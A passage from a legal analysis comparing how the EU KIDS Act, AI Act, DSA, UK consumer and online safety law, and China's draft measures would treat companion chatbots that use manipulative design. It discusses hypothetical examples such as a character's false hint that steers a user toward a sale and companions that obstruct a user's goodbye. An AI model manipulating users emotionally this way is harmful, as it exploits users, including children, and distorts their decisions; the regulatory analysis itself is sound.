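Galissaire also questions the proposal's reliance on parents. The proposal sets no minimum age for chatbots, and children under 13 would get access through parental tools. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures to make online services* reports that the committee had wanted a minimum age of 16 for companions unless parents agreed. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, 40 percent of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put it at 26 percent. This gap suggests that some parents don't know about the use they would have to supervise. Of the teenagers who used companions, 59 percent felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 percent for general-purpose chatbots. As Galissaire notes, this is a feeling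 and not a diagnosis, but a provider could ask its users about it every month.

### How far the new EU laws have got

The KIDS Act is still a proposal and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Telecompaper's *EU presents plans for online age checks in new Kids Act legislation* reports that the Commission promises to investigate violations within 90 days once the rules apply. National authorities and the Commission would supervise chatbots through the system set up for the AI Act.

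When ministers debated the proposal on 20 November 2026, they argued mostly about social media, according to *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Estonia opposed age limits altogether, several countries disliked the limited accounts planned for 13- and 14-year-olds, and Germany had doubts about making parents prove custody. Safety by design, the part that includes the chatbot duties, had broad support. Article 14 is therefore more likely to survive than the age limits, though its wording could still change. Delays over the age limits would also delay Article 14.

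The Digital Fairness Act would matter more for adults like Dana. Members of the European Parliament want it to cover dark patterns and harmful gamification. The Commission's consultation on the Act closed in October 2025. At that time, Lewis Silkin's *European Parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules to make online services* (2025) expected a draft in 2026. In late September 2026, Galissaire still described the Act as forthcoming. Until there is a text, nobody can say whether a locked scene would count as harmful gamification, and an assessor should give the Act no weight.

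### The United Kingdom

British consumer law closely resembles the EU directive. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, uses the same ideas of an average consumer and a transactional decision, so Ivo's false hint carries about as much legal risk in Britain as in the EU. The bigger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken these rules, without going to court first, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

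The Online Safety Act 2023 is a worse fit. It covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that this can include chatbots that search several websites or let users share the characters they create. A company-made character that talks privately to one user may fall outside all three groups. The Act also doesn't count text-only material as pornography, so Duskline might need a proper age check for the picture behind the blur but have no duty to Leo over a written scene.

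In February 2026 the British government announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. This was a response to Grok, and Ofcom had opened an investigation into X the month before. The change would do little about a gamified refusal, because teasing someone is legal. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a more relevant government proposal, apparently Britain's, to put an age gate on chatbots designed for sexual role-play and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots generally. The piece notes that nobody has defined that phrase yet. If it includes flirtation, the restriction would cover Ivo's refusal as well as the scene he is refusing.

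Ofcom has begun to collect evidence. Its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, brings together its research and a discussion paper on companions and online safety. Ofcom reported the same day that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults. A discussion paper creates no duties, but it usually shows which issues a regulator is considering.

### China

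China's approach is the most direct, because it regulates dependency and exits for adults as well as children. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The details below come from that draft and may differ from the final wording, so a company offering a companion chatbot in China should check them against the text in force.

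The draft bars providers from designing services with the goal of inducing dependency, controlling users' psychology or replacing social contact. Providers must watch for signs of dependency and intervene if it becomes serious. They must tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and show a further pop-up when users seem to be relying on it too much. After two hours of continuous use, the app must remind users to take a break. Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

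The rule on leaving is particularly relevant to the evidence on farewells. A companion must offer a convenient way out and may not obstruct a user who wants to leave. If the user asks to stop, by button or in words, the service must stop promptly. A character that answers a goodbye by hinting at one more thing would plausibly breach this rule, though a breach is less certain under Washington's law. An assessor could test compliance by following a script and timing the response, without deciding whether anyone had become dependent.

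Ivo's tease is less clearly covered. The draft also prohibits inducing users to make unreasonable decisions through misleading information or "emotional traps", which seems to describe a false hint that leads to a sale. But the phrase is vague enough to cover much ordinary flirtation, and a regulator with few outside checks can interpret it as broadly as it likes. Monitoring people's emotions for signs of dependency also means collecting very private information. A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* worries that banning companions could make loneliness worse. The exit and reminder duties don't ban companions, so that objection applies mainly to stricter measures.

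### The tests side by side

The last column is legal inference throughout. It assumes a refusal like Ivo's, with a false hint that leads towards a sale.

| Test | Who is covered | Is intent needed? | What harm must be shown | Would it catch a gamified refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Any AI system in the EU | No, an effect is enough | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Rarely. The harm is usually too small |
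| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The same, where it exploits age, disability or social or economic situation | No | The same | Possibly for children, especially with unpredictable rewards |
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | No | Impaired choice, with no further harm | Probably not in a private chat |
| DSA, systemic risk duties | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | No | A systemic risk, not injury to one person | Only as part of a wider pattern |
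| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with EU consumers | No | A likely change in the average consumer's decision | Yes, this is the best fit |
| GDPR | Anyone processing personal data of people in the EU | No | None for a breach | Only if the tease extracts data or consent |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposal) | Companions and general chatbots that minors can use | No, likelihood is enough | Likely emotional dependency | Plausibly for minors, if the tease relies on the relationship |
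| UK consumer law | Any business dealing with UK consumers | No | A likely change in the average consumer's decision | Yes, for the same reasons as in the EU |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services with shared user content, search or pornography | No | Illegal content, or content harmful to children | Not for its wording |
| China's draft measures | Services that imitate a person and interact emotionally | For the ban on dependency as a design goal, but not for the exit duty | None for the exit duty | Plausibly, and more clearly if it obstructs a goodbye |
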